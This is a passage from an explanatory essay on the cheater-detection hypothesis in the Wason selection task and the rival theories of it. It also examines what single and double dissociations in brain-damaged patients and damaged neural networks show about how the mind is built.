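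To test whether practice explains the difference, Cosmides wrote rules that no participant could have met before. Under one rule, a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, the men of a tribe prize cassava root as an aphrodisiac, so eating it is a benefit and the tattoo is the requirement. In the other story, the same rule merely describes how things are. Over 70 per cent of participants solved such problems when the rule was a social contract, and fewer than 25 per cent when it was descriptive. People did as well on these strange contracts as on familiar ones. Practice with particular rules therefore cannot explain the result, although people might have learned a general idea of a fair bargain and applied it here.

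Another possibility is that social contracts prompt people to reason logically. Cosmides tested this with switched rules, in which the two halves of the rule change places. A firm's pension rule illustrates the difference:

| Employee on the card | "If you get a pension, you must have worked over 10 years" | "If you have worked over 10 years, you get a pension" |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a pension | P | Q |
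| Gets no pension | not-P | not-Q |
| Worked over 10 years | Q | P |
| Worked under 10 years | not-Q | not-P |

An employee cheats the firm by taking a pension after working for less than ten years. In the standard version, the cards that could reveal this are P and not-Q, which is also the logical answer. In the switched version, they are Q and not-P. The logical answer is still P and not-Q, but those cards now represent people who worked long enough and people with no pension, none of whom can have cheated. About 70 per cent of participants chose Q and not-P when the rule was an unfamiliar switched contract, but virtually nobody did when the same rule was descriptive. Cosmides had predicted this logically wrong answer, and no earlier experiment had produced it.

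In a 1992 study that Cosmides and Tooby describe, Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug kept the rule the same and changed the participant's role. People who took the employer's side checked employees who had a pension and employees who had worked too little (P and not-Q in the standard version). People who took the employee's side checked those without a pension and those who had worked long enough (not-P and Q), because an employer cheats by withholding a pension that someone has earned. In an exchange, one side's benefit is the other side's requirement, so what counts as cheating depends on whose side one takes. Someone who considered only the rule's logical form would give the same answer in both roles.

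These experiments refute the idea that social contracts simply make people reason by formal logic. They are weaker evidence against explanations based on how people understand the rule. People often interpret the "if" in a conditional promise as "if and only if", so that employees get a pension if, and only if, they have worked for over ten years. Either side can break such a rule, and the participant's role determines which breach matters to them. Someone who understands the switched rule this way makes no logical mistake by choosing Q and not-P.

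### What did the instructions ask?

In *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the psychologist Vittorio Girotto (2002) point out a further problem with the switched rules. In Cosmides's cassava story, Big Kiku makes an offer to four men. The instructions asked whether he had got away with cheating any of them, and then which cards would show whether he had broken his word. Both questions have the same answer under the standard rule, and 71 per cent of participants gave it. Their answers differ under the switched rule, taken literally, so the 75 per cent who chose the cheater's cards may simply have answered the question about cheating.

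Sperber and Girotto argue that answering that question does not require reasoning about a rule. A cheater is someone who has taken the benefit and has not met the requirement. People can find possible cheaters by picking the two cards that each show one of these features, and the same method works for any category that combines two features. Sperber and Girotto gave 100 Italian students one of three such problems. Among students looking for orders that might involve cheating, because the buyer had paid and received nothing, 68 per cent chose the right cards. Among those looking for gliders, which fly without an engine, 73 per cent did. Among those looking for an arbitrary category, food that was not Italian, 91 per cent did.

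Sperber and Girotto also repeated an experiment by Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in which a farmer with spare potatoes meets four villagers. In one version they offer him corn if he gives them potatoes, and in the other each side just states what it wants. Fiddick and his colleagues asked which cards could reveal someone who had cheated the farmer. With the conditional offer, 66 per cent of people answered correctly, and without it 50 per cent did. They concluded that people reason about the exchange rather than the words "if" and "then". Sperber and Girotto got 33 and 43 per cent, and could not confidently explain why they failed to replicate the first figure. When they asked other participants to find people who had made an exchange with the farmer, the most common choice was the pair of cards for an honest exchange, which 33 per cent chose with the conditional offer and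 53 per cent without it. Only 10 per cent chose the cheater's cards with the conditional offer, and nobody did without it. So people who recognise an exchange, and take one side in it, don't automatically look for cheaters.

This criticism removes much of the value of any experiment that tells people to look for cheaters. It does not apply to the car problem, which asks only whether any teenager is breaking the parents' rule. But the story warns that teenagers are sometimes irresponsible, and that hint might also affect people's answers.

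### Permission schemas

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people acquire a general schema for permissions from repeated experience with social rules. It has four parts, each of which settles what to do with one card:

1. Anyone who takes the action must meet the precondition, so check P.
2. Anyone who does not take the action need not meet the precondition, so ignore not-P.
3. Anyone who has met the precondition may take the action, so ignore Q.
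4. Anyone who has not met the precondition must not take the action, so check not-Q.

The schema gives the right answer for the car rule and, because it is abstract, for the cassava rule too. It also works for precaution rules, such as the rule that anyone working with toxic gases must wear a gas mask. People do about as well on these as on social contracts, although nobody who breaks one is cheating. If Cheng and Holyoak are right, people catch cheaters with a more general ability to understand permissions.

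The schema doesn't include benefits, so people should do equally well whether or not they would enjoy the permitted action. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, tested this with laws made by the elders of a tribe. One law required anyone going out at night to tie a small piece of red volcanic rock around the ankle. In the other versions, the law applied to anyone staying home at night or to anyone taking out the garbage. Each participant saw one problem and had to say which cards could show that someone had broken the law, so Sperber and Girotto's objection to double questions does not apply.

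The participants were students, who generally like going out. Of the 25 who saw the version about going out, 80 per cent answered correctly, compared with 52 per cent for staying home and 44 per cent for taking out the garbage. A parallel study turned the rule into a precaution by adding that taking out the garbage was dangerous and that the rock gave protection. In that study, 72 per cent answered correctly.

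A second experiment used a rule from Sears, an American chain of department stores, where a manager had to approve any sale over $30. Cosmides regards this as a social contract, because the store lets customers have expensive goods only if they seem able to pay. Her critics regard it as a permission rule without an exchange. The researchers compared it with two rules about inventory forms, which give nobody an obvious benefit:

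| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A manager must approve sales over $30 | 72% |
| A manager must sign blue inventory forms | 48% |
| Staff must file blue inventory forms in a certain place | 32% |

These results are strong evidence against a schema that works equally well for all permissions. The evidence for the individual comparisons is weaker than for the overall trend. Each group had 25 people, and the results for going out and staying home differ by seven people. Cosmides and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the first two Sears rules would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Going out at night can be dangerous as well as enjoyable, so some students may have read the law about going out as a precaution.

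The rules without benefits still produced 32 to 52 per cent correct answers, more than descriptive rules usually do. Some participants may have imagined a benefit, as the researchers suggest for the signed forms. People might also find rules about what is allowed or required easier in general, and benefits might help them further.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor offered a simpler explanation of why rules about obligation are easier to check. *Why we are so good at catching cheaters* (2000) argues that the evidence for the module depends on a mistaken assumption about deontic conditionals, which are "if" statements about what people may or must do. When participants check the doctor's rule, they have to reason about a claim that may be false, but they take the parents' rule as given and reason from it. The parents' rule requires anyone who borrowed the car to fill the tank, so participants only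 have to look for people who borrowed the car and did not fill it. On this view, people do better with rules about obligation because checking them is a different and easier task.

In a reply in the collection *Moral Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (2008) quote Fodor as calling the general method a "perfectly sensible" way to test whether inference depends on content. But they complain that he ignored experiments that contradict his explanation. All the laws about volcanic rock are deontic, and participants take all of them as given, so if Fodor were right, people should find them equally easy. Cosmides and Tooby also list Philip Beaman's reply to Fodor, *Why are we good at detecting cheaters?*, among several papers that found poor performance on permission rules without a benefit.

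The philosopher David Buller took up Fodor's explanation in 2005, but the same evidence counts against his version, because neither he nor Fodor can explain why one deontic rule is harder than another. Their point still weakens the original comparison between the disease rule and the car rule, since some of that gap may come from the difference between testing a claim and enforcing a rule. Comparisons between two deontic rules are better evidence for the module, and they show smaller gaps, about 24 to 40 percentage points rather than 50.

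### Intentions and opportunities

Cosmides and Tooby made the more surprising prediction that people should be worse at detecting accidental violations of an agreement than deliberate ones, even though the victim loses just as much. They believe the module evolved to identify people who are disposed to cheat, so that others can avoid cooperating with them in future, and an accidental violation does not reveal such a disposition.

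Cosmides and colleagues tested this with a rule that only students who live in Dover City may attend Dover High, a good school that the town's high taxes pay for. Four volunteers had sorted the students' documents, and participants had to check for violations. The rule stayed the same while the story about the volunteers changed:

- Each volunteer was the mother of a teenager and had processed her own child's documents, so she might have cheated. In this version, 68 per cent of participants answered correctly.
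- The volunteers were angry with their supervisor and wanted to cause chaos, but would not gain a school place. Here 45 per cent answered correctly.
- The volunteers were helpful but absent-minded elderly women who might have made mistakes. Only 27 per cent answered correctly.

A larger experiment, with about 350 people, separately varied whether the volunteers would benefit, whether they intended to break the rule, and whether they could easily do so. To make cheating harder, some versions replaced the students' names with code numbers, so that a mother could not tell which documents were her child's. With all three factors present, 64 per cent of people answered correctly, compared with 46 per cent with two factors and 26 per cent with one. Removing the last factor made no further difference.

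The rule never changed, so these results are hard to explain by how people interpret it. They also count against the idea that people are simply good at noticing losses, since the school loses as much from a mistake as from fraud. With precaution rules, by contrast, Fiddick found that people detect accidental and deliberate violations equally well, as one would expect if they are looking for people in danger.

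Cosmides and colleagues conclude that the module works with "pinpoint accuracy" and stays inactive when a search is unlikely to reveal a cheater. The effect seems more gradual than that, because nearly half of participants found violations by saboteurs, who did not want a school place, and each missing factor lowered the score by about 20 points until it reached 26 per cent. Each person's module could still be either active or inactive, with fewer people's modules becoming active as the cues are removed. Each participant gave only one answer, so the data are not enough to tell which description is correct.

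The complete story may have worked best for another reason. A mother who wants a place for her own child will make one kind of false assignment, sending an outsider to Dover High. Absent-minded or angry volunteers might just as easily send a Dover child elsewhere, and so might a mother who cannot tell which documents are her child's. The story points to a single kind of error only when all three factors are present, and that is the error the right cards could reveal. This would explain the high score for the complete story without assuming a cheater module, but not why people did better with two factors than with one.

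### Relevance

Sperber, Francesco Cara and Girotto had already proposed in 1995 that people solve the selection task mainly by understanding it. They drew on relevance theory, which holds that listeners interpret what someone says by looking for a meaning that would be worth communicating. The task asks people which cards bear on a rule. In their account, people form an impression of which cases would matter while understanding the rule, and they choose cards on that basis without needing to reason further.

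From this theory, Sperber and his colleagues derived a recipe for making people give the right answer. Sperber and Girotto (2002) set it out in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*:

1. Choose P and Q so that the combination of P and not-Q is easier to imagine than the combination of P and Q.
2. Tell a story in which it matters more whether there are cases of P and not-Q.
3. Present the rule in a way that sounds natural.

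They applied the recipe to a descriptive rule about Bagurstan, an imaginary principality with hardly any welfare state. Its prince claims that the economy provides work for everyone, and that if a person is of working age, that person has a job. The obvious counterexample is an unemployed person, a familiar idea with its own word. Seventy per cent of participants correctly checked the person of working age and the person without a job. In a control version, the prince said that people over 65 have no jobs, and only 25 per cent answered correctly. The counterexample there is a working pensioner, which is a less familiar category, and nothing in the story makes it important.

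The same method can make people fail with a deontic rule. In a 2001 study by Girotto, Sperber and two colleagues, participants read about a travel agency whose clients had to be immunised against cholera before travelling to East Africa. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent of participants chose P and not-Q, the cards for clients who might have broken it. When participants were told that the rule had lapsed and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15 per cent chose those cards, while 71 per cent chose P and Q, which would identify travellers who had been immunised unnecessarily. Sperber and Girotto accept that a cheater module could explain why fewer people chose P and not-Q, since ignoring a lapsed rule is not cheating, but it would not explain why most chose P and Q rather than choosing at random.

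The Bagurstan result weakens the case for a module more than the other result does. People did about as well on the prince's claim as on the car rule, even though the prince's claim involves no exchange, permission or danger. A high score is therefore not distinctive evidence of a module for detecting cheaters.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied with a principle they call pre-emptive specificity. If two systems in the mind compete to process the same input, the more specialised one should win, because it has more knowledge of the problem. They argue that relevance may guide choices in most selection tasks, but the cheater module determines the choice when the task involves a social contract. Sperber and Girotto answer that the two systems do not compete for the same input. People have to understand a story before they can recognise an exchange in it, and by then they already have what seems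 to be an answer.

This answer assumes that the module has no part in understanding the story. Cosmides and Tooby think it does. In their theory, the mind translates a social contract into benefits, requirements and entitlements even when the text mentions none of these. If so, understanding the problem can't be clearly separated from detecting the cheater, and the two explanations are harder to test against each other. Fiddick and his colleagues concede that relevance and the module may be confounded in deontic problems, but point out that "the confound works both ways".

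Cosmides and colleagues later argued that relevance cannot explain the school experiment. Discovering a violation should be most relevant when mothers are trying to cheat despite the code numbers, because it would show that the safeguard had failed. Yet only 46 per cent of people answered correctly in that condition, compared with 64 per cent when cheating was easy. A relevance theorist could reply that code numbers make successful fraud seem less likely, and so less worth looking for. That may be right, but the theory becomes much less testable if its supporters decide what is relevant after seeing the results. The Bagurstan experiment is better evidence for the theory, because relevance theorists predicted the outcome.

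Sperber and Girotto criticise this evidence even though they accept that evolved modules exist. Sperber defends massive modularity, and both regard the ability to understand what a speaker means as an evolved module. They conclude that the selection task cannot test the cheater-detection hypothesis, but they do not claim that the hypothesis is false. The anthropologist Scott Atran similarly argued that the data allow several interpretations and do not favour Cosmides's.

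### Is cheater detection automatic?

Researchers have also tested how much mental effort the task requires. If people detect cheaters with a dedicated mechanism that works by itself, their success should not depend much on general mental ability or on whether they are busy with something else. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013) tested this in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, using Cosmides's original unfamiliar rules. In all three experiments, some people saw a social contract version and others saw a descriptive version as a control.

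They scored answers with the falsification index:

FI = (P + not-Q) − (not-P + Q)

Each term is 1 if the participant turned over that card and 0 if not, so the right answer scores 2, the common answer, P and Q, scores 0, and P alone scores 1.

In the first experiment, 117 psychology students solved one problem each and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short sums with tempting wrong answers. Scores on the test had a correlation of 0.38 with performance on the descriptive rule and 0.16 with performance on the social contract. The second correlation was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that only the descriptive version depends on cognitive capacity, but they did not test whether the two correlations differ. With 55 and 54 people in the two groups, a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.23, so it could easily be due to chance.

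The second experiment compared 98 adolescents, aged about 15 on average, with 93 who were about two years older. The older group did better on the descriptive rule, but not on the social contract. This time Van Lier and colleagues tested whether the effect of age differed between the two versions, and found a small difference.

The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers manipulated mental effort directly. They divided 281 students into four groups, each of which solved one of the two versions with or without an additional memory task. Students given the memory task saw four dots on a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds and had to remember their positions until after choosing their cards. They reproduced 88 per cent of the dots correctly, so they were evidently trying. The memory task worsened performance on the descriptive rule but made no detectable difference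 on the social contract. The contrast between the two versions was again small but statistically significant.

Other studies have found the opposite. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 selection problems, and general intelligence predicted performance on evolutionarily familiar content better than on arbitrary content. Margaret McKinnon and Morris Moscovitch (2007) found that a second task made people worse at social contract problems. Van Lier and colleagues attribute this last result to when the second task was introduced. It came before participants read the story, so they may not have understood the story properly. In the dot experiment, participants read the story first.

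Because of that timing, the experiment does little to distinguish the module explanation from the relevance explanation. If Sperber and Girotto are right, people have mostly worked out their answer by the time they have understood the story. A memory task that begins afterwards should then interfere little with the answer, while one that begins earlier should interfere more, so both explanations fit both results.

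Van Lier and colleagues say that an automatic process need not be modular, and Barrett and Kurzban's definition also allows modules that are not automatic. The third experiment shows that people can choose the right cards for a social contract while a second task occupies some of the mental resources they need to do the same for a descriptive rule. This is evidence against the view that a single effortful process solves both problems. It does not show whether the easier process is dedicated to detecting cheaters, or why it is easier.

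### From answers to mechanisms

People's answers can rule out a theory that predicts different answers. Formal logic fails because people who see switched rules choose the cheater's cards, and Cheng and Holyoak's schema fails because people find some permission rules much harder than others. Cosmides and Tooby relied largely on this kind of elimination. They once listed six rival explanations that they considered eliminated, and by 2015 their list had grown to ten. But elimination leaves a single explanation only if the list is complete, and psychologists have proposed at least sixteen theories of the selection task.

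A better argument for the module is that its supporters predicted several of the results, including the effect of mistakes, before anyone had looked for them. These successful predictions are good evidence that people distinguish taking a benefit from merely acting, and cheating from making a mistake. That is nearly enough evidence for a module in Pietraszewski and Wertz's functional sense.

This evidence does not show that people draw these distinctions with a separate mechanism. Samuels's library model, in which a general reasoner uses specialised knowledge, could produce the same answers. The reasoner would need only the knowledge that cheaters act on purpose and for gain, and that carelessness with toxic gas is dangerous whatever the motive. It would then ignore accidents when checking for cheaters and look for them when checking for carelessness, as people do. Changing the wording of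 the cards will not reveal whether a single mechanism uses both pieces of knowledge or each has a mechanism of its own.

Cosmides and Tooby's theory also predicts that someone could lose the ability to reason about social contracts and still reason normally about precautions. They believe that a patient known as R.M., who had damage to both sides of his brain, is such a case.

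## What does it show when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another?

R.M. was 25 when a bicycle accident in 1974 damaged both sides of his brain. He lost many memories from before the accident, but his later IQ scores were normal (92 on the verbal part and 102 on the rest). He volunteered at a hospital five days a week, and his coworkers liked him. But his family said he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

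*Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) tested whether a man with brain damage could still detect cheaters on the selection task. If he could not, but still reasoned normally about precautions, the two kinds of reasoning would seem to depend on different mechanisms.

### One patient and 41 problems

The accident damaged R.M.'s orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, and the front of both temporal lobes. It also cut off both amygdalae from their main source of input. The amygdalae help people recognise danger and other people's emotions.

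Stone and her colleagues gave him 18 social contract problems and 23 precaution problems. One of the contracts allowed people to go canoeing only if their bunk house was clean, and one of the precautions required a safety mask for work with toxic chemicals. For comparison they tested two other patients, R.B. and B.G., whose injuries overlapped with his, and they had 37 people without brain damage answer each problem. The percentages of correct answers were:

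| | R.M. | R.B. | B.G. | Controls (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution rules | 70.0 | 85.0 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Social contract rules | 38.9 | 83.0 | 100 | 69.8 |

This is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. The researchers took care to rule out the possibility that the contract problems were simply harder, so that any brain injury would affect them first. The two sets of problems had the same logical form and almost the same average length (153.7 and 154.0 words), and controls did equally well on both. The problems R.M. got wrong were not the ones controls found difficult. R.B. had lost more brain tissue than R.M. but showed no such gap between the two sets, so the size of the injury does not explain it either.

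The numbers are small, however. R.M. solved seven of the 18 contracts, while the average control solved between 12 and 13. The gap between his two scores was 31 percentage points, about 2.6 standard deviations from the controls' average gap of 1.2 points (standard deviation 11.5).

That comparison probably overstates how unusual he was. Most controls solved either most of the problems or hardly any, so chance could produce little difference between their scores on the two sets. R.M. solved about 55 per cent overall, and at that rate chance alone would produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Stone and colleagues also compared his two scores directly and got z = 1.96, exactly at the usual two-sided significance threshold. The deficit is probably real, but it amounts to five or six problems.

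It is also unclear what R.M. had lost, because he had trouble understanding other people's minds. When he was asked which words have to do with the mind, such as "know" and "imagine", his answers matched normal ones 82 per cent of the time, compared with every time for words to do with the body. His injury might have damaged a general ability to think about minds. Reasoning about exchange requires that ability, because it involves working out what each side wants, but reasoning about precautions, such as those against toxic chemicals, does not. In that case the two kinds of reasoning do use different machinery, but the damaged part is not dedicated to exchange.

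Stone and her colleagues write that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or the amygdala alone can impair the understanding of other minds but is not enough to impair cheater detection. The best evidence for this would be a patient who understands minds poorly but still detects cheaters. Neither R.B. nor B.G. fits this description, because they scored between 96 and 100 per cent on the tests of mental-state words and of noticing a social blunder.

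### The missing opposite

In a double dissociation, one case of damage impairs X and spares Y, and another does the reverse. Stone and colleagues wrote that a case of the reverse pattern would significantly strengthen their finding, and suggested looking for one among patients with damage to the anterior cingulate or the medial frontal cortex, who may not feel normal anxiety about danger.

Nobody seems to have published one since. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) argue that none is needed, because a second patient is useful mainly for ruling out a difference in difficulty, and the researchers had already matched the problems for difficulty. The controls also averaged only about 70 per cent, so a ceiling effect could not have hidden a difference. They conclude that R.M.'s case refutes every theory on which one mechanism handles both kinds of rule, including Cheng and Holyoak's permission schema and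 Sperber's relevance theory.

The controls' average of 70 per cent combines a large group who scored 65 per cent or better with about 15 per cent of people who scored 20 per cent or less on every kind of problem, apparently because they paid no attention to the rules. So the average doesn't show how close the attentive controls were to their limit, or that R.M.'s 70 per cent on precautions was normal for him. He might have solved nearly all the precaution problems before his accident, as B.G. did even after one, in which case both of R.M.'s abilities declined, one more than the other.

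Evidence from psychiatric patients is mixed. In 1987 Vera Maljkovic found that people with schizophrenia reasoned poorly about logic but normally about cheaters. A later study compared 25 people with schizophrenia, 25 with depression and 25 controls, and the schizophrenic group did worse on social contracts, precautions and descriptive rules. Once the researchers adjusted for verbal intelligence, the deficit in social contracts disappeared and the other two remained. This is the closest result to the reverse of R.M.'s pattern, but it depends on a statistical adjustment to group averages, and no individual patient showed it. In *Neural Correlates of Cognitive Dysfunction in Conditional Reasoning in Schizophrenia* (2024), 24 patients were again less accurate than 30 controls, and precaution rules produced the highest scores of any type, so the problems differed in difficulty.

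Psychopaths tend to cheat and take reckless risks, so Elsa Ermer and Kent Kiehl tested how well they reason about social exchange rules and precautionary rules. *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* (2010) reports that imprisoned psychopaths did worse than other prisoners on both kinds of rule but not on descriptive rules. The sample was 67 prisoners, according to UPI (2010). A single mechanism for both kinds of rule would explain this result, but so would two separate mechanisms if psychopathy affects both. Researchers have found a similar joint deficit in alcoholics, which López Astorga (2013), in *Alcoholism and Conditional Reasoning*, suggests may come from a general difficulty in using heuristics.

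### Scanning people who have no damage

If reasoning about contracts and reasoning about precautions use different machinery, they might also activate different parts of a healthy brain. For *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006) scanned 20 people and analysed 12, excluding four who reasoned poorly and four for technical reasons. Participants read a story containing a rule, then saw eight cards one at a time and decided whether the person on each card could have broken the rule. This let the researchers examine brain activity separately while participants read the rule and while they looked for violators.

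Reading social contracts produced more activity than reading precautions in parts of both temporal lobes and in the posterior cingulate, areas that other studies had linked to thinking about minds. One of these areas, in the right anterior temporal lobe, was close to part of R.M.'s injury. Precautions produced more activity in other areas, mostly in the frontal lobe and elsewhere in the cingulate.

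During the search, no area was more active for contracts than for precautions, although a cheater detector should be most active then. Ermer and colleagues reply that people need to infer desires only while interpreting the rule, and add that the card responses were brief and gave a weaker signal. Several areas were more active when people looked for broken precautions than when they looked for cheaters, which counts against Sperber and Girotto's view that choosing the cards is the same simple sorting in both cases.

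Some of these small areas may be false positives, because the study had 12 participants and used a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the number of places examined. The researchers found that the difference held across individual stories, but they measured it in areas they had selected for showing that difference in the same data. The results also fit poorly with earlier scanning studies. Two of those studies found more activity for contracts than for precautions in the upper inner part of the frontal lobe, where Ermer and her colleagues found more activity for precautions.

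### One resource and two tasks

The difficulty with single dissociations appeared long before R.M. In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' brains and tested how well they ran mazes. Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation* that destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could run a simpler maze even after losing half their cortex. Both tasks seem to draw on the same tissue, with the complex maze needing more of it, so the results don't justify inferring that rats have a module for complex mazes.

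A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose two abilities, X and Y, both depend on a resource r, which is 1 in a healthy brain and 0 when it is gone. X needs 0.4 of the resource to work perfectly, and Y needs 0.8:

X = min(1, r / 0.4)

Y = min(1, r / 0.8)

A healthy person scores 100 per cent on both X and Y. If an injury leaves r at 0.4, X stays at 100 per cent and Y falls to 50. The patient shows a perfect single dissociation, although there is only one mechanism. Equal scores in healthy people do not rule this out, so Cosmides and Tooby's argument depends on their claim that the controls scored below ceiling.

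No loss of r can produce a patient with the opposite pattern, in which Y is intact and X is at half. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed the double dissociation to rule out this kind of explanation. If a patient has lost visual discrimination but can still tell objects apart by touch, the visual task might just be more fragile. Finding that damage elsewhere in the brain has the reverse effect rules out that explanation.

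Even then, one has to compare the right numbers. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called the misleading cases resource artefacts. Imagine that performance on X collapses quickly as the resource runs out, while performance on Y declines slowly. Two patients who have lost different amounts might then score as follows:

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
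| Patient A, who has lost a little | 90% | 70% |
| Patient B, who has lost a lot | 10% | 40% |

Patient A may be better at task X than at task Y, while patient B is better at Y than at X. If A outperforms B on both tasks, this apparent double dissociation could arise because both tasks depend on a single resource and A has more of it left. To exclude that explanation, A must do better than B on X, and B must do better than A on Y.

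### Two parts and no specialists

Suppose a pair of patients meets that condition. It still does not follow that each ability has a part of the brain to itself. Let a and b be two parts, each equal to 1 when healthy and 0 when destroyed, and let both abilities use both parts in different proportions:

X = 0.8a + 0.2b

Y = 0.2a + 0.8b

If destroying part a reduces ability X to 20 per cent of capacity and ability Y to 80 per cent, and destroying part b does the reverse, then neither part is dedicated to one ability, because each contributes to both. If the tests are easy enough that anyone at 80 per cent of capacity gets full marks, each patient will appear to have one ability completely intact.

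How well the spared ability survives therefore indicates how much the damaged part contributes to it. If we replace the 0.2 with a smaller number, ε, and the 0.8 with 1 − ε, destroying b leaves X at 1 − ε. So if X stays at 98 per cent of normal on a test without a ceiling, b contributes at most 2 per cent to it. This holds only if the injury destroyed all of b. If it destroyed half, b might contribute 4 per cent. Researchers also seldom know how well a patient performed before the injury, and contributions to a real ability may not simply add up.

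In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed reversed association as a pattern that would guarantee that more than one process is at work. An ordinary double dissociation does not guarantee this, because a single process might help with one task and hinder the other. For example, caution could improve accuracy on task X and slow people down on task Y, so a reckless patient and an over-cautious one would differ in opposite directions on the two tasks. Reversed association requires at least three data points. Suppose controls score 90 on both tasks, patient A scores 85 on X and 40 on Y, and patient B scores 40 on X and 85 on Y. Patient A scores lower than controls on both tasks, but higher than patient B on X and lower on Y. Differences in a single quantity cannot produce this pattern, provided that each score only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the quantity increases.

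Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) agree that a reversed association is sufficient to infer at least two processes. But the example with a and b also produces a reversed association. Two processes need not be two modules, and the proof gives no reason to think that either process serves only one task. Even a part that contributes nothing to Y may serve a third ability that nobody tested. Davies points out that Teuber had evidence that the temporal lobes matter for telling things apart by sight but not by touch, and had no evidence about hearing.

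### Damaging artificial networks

In the 1990s researchers began to test these inferences on neural networks, whose structure they already knew. The best-known example concerns two patients with a severe reading disorder. One read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, while the other, known as C.A.V., read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. This naturally suggested that the brain stores or processes the two kinds of word separately.

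David Plaut showed in 1995 that a network without such a division could produce the same pattern. The network, which he developed with Shallice, learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. As James McClelland and Gary Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words therefore benefited more from the recurrent connections, which correct an imprecise first guess. Abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning. As a result, damage to the feed-forward connections harmed abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harmed concrete words more.

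The network did have two parts, since its feed-forward and recurrent connections do different jobs, and the double dissociation correctly revealed that division. But neither part is dedicated to concrete or abstract words. A psychologist who had only the two patients would probably have mislabeled the parts by naming them after the two kinds of words.

Plaut also found that random lesions of the same size in the same place varied widely in their effects, and a few produced the opposite of the usual deficit. Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett took this further in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) by damaging a network with a single route and a single mechanism. By chance, some lesions hurt one kind of item more and some hurt the other more, and the apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If neuropsychologists see many patients and publish the most striking,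 they will collect such extreme cases. This is a reason to look for several similar patients and to ask how many others the researchers tested.

Other simulations limit this argument. In 1995 John Bullinaria and Nick Chater trained networks in which every unit contributed to every task. They found convincing double dissociations mainly in very small networks, where losing a few units mattered a lot. In larger networks the effects of individual units averaged out, and damage consistently affected the same kind of item first. Brains have far more neurons than these networks had units, so chance effects of individual units are a poor explanation for a large, repeatable dissociation. This reasoning does not apply to Plaut's example, in which the two sets of connections have different functions.

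Chater (2003) nevertheless denies that double dissociation can, as a matter of principle, reliably reveal the structure of the mind. He would judge each case on its merits, together with other experiments and computational models.

### Evidence without proof

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone made a more sweeping objection in *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001). Patients rarely lose exactly one ability, so researchers have to decide which patients are "pure" cases and which have some additional problem, usually with the help of a theory about which modules exist. The pure cases then appear to confirm the theory used to select them. If a new patient doesn't fit, researchers can divide a module in two, with no obvious point at which they must stop.

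Max Coltheart and Martin Davies replied in 2003 that no theory in any science follows deductively from data, since a theory that explains the data has to go beyond them. Davies later argued that neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and never had a special rule that led from double dissociations to modules. On this view, a network like Plaut's is useful because it adds a rival explanation. Teuber once wrote of "conclusive proof", but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz was already saying that the inference was not logically certain. Shallice also warned that it is a fallacy to reason that, since modules would produce double dissociations and double dissociations exist, modules must exist.

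This answers the charge that neuropsychologists rely on bad logic, but it does not entirely answer Van Orden and his colleagues. A comparison between explanations is fair only if the researchers did not choose the evidence to suit one of them. Researchers can guard against this by setting the tests and the criteria for including patients in advance, and by counting the patients who don't fit the expected pattern.

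The explanation also depends on assumptions about brain damage, of which Davies lists three. They are that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components, that damage can remove components but not create new ones, and that everyone's mind has the same components before injury. Without the third assumption, two patients could not be compared. A patient may also compensate using components that still work. This is consistent with all three assumptions, but it can hide what was lost, as backup attention heads can in a language model.

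Knowing where the damage is helps to choose between explanations. Teuber's definition of a double dissociation required the two patients to have lesions in different places, but modern neuropsychologists dropped that requirement because they wanted to study the mind rather than the brain. Davies argues that evidence about location can still make one psychological theory more credible than another. If several patients who lose one ability all have damage in one place, and several who lose the other all have damage in a different place, chance variation becomes a much worse explanation.

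We can know which damaged part impairs an ability without knowing what that part does. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that researchers can switch on and off in mice with light. Researchers reactivated cells there that had been active when the mice were in a harmless place, while shocking the mice in a different place. The mice later froze in the harmless place, and the researchers concluded that these cells store memories. Mace counts at least six functions that would fit the same results, including storing a memory, storing an index to a memory kept elsewhere, and telling similar memories apart.

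Better-timed interventions can rule out some of the candidates. In 2017 other researchers switched off the dentate gyrus either while mice were learning to fear a place or while they were remembering it. Switching it off during learning prevented the memory from forming, but switching it off later did not prevent recall. But when the mice had to distinguish the frightening place from a similar one, the dentate gyrus did matter during recall for some of them. R.M.'s injury did not allow this kind of control, because it was permanent and affected everything he did on the selection task, from reading the story to choosing the cards.

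### Faces

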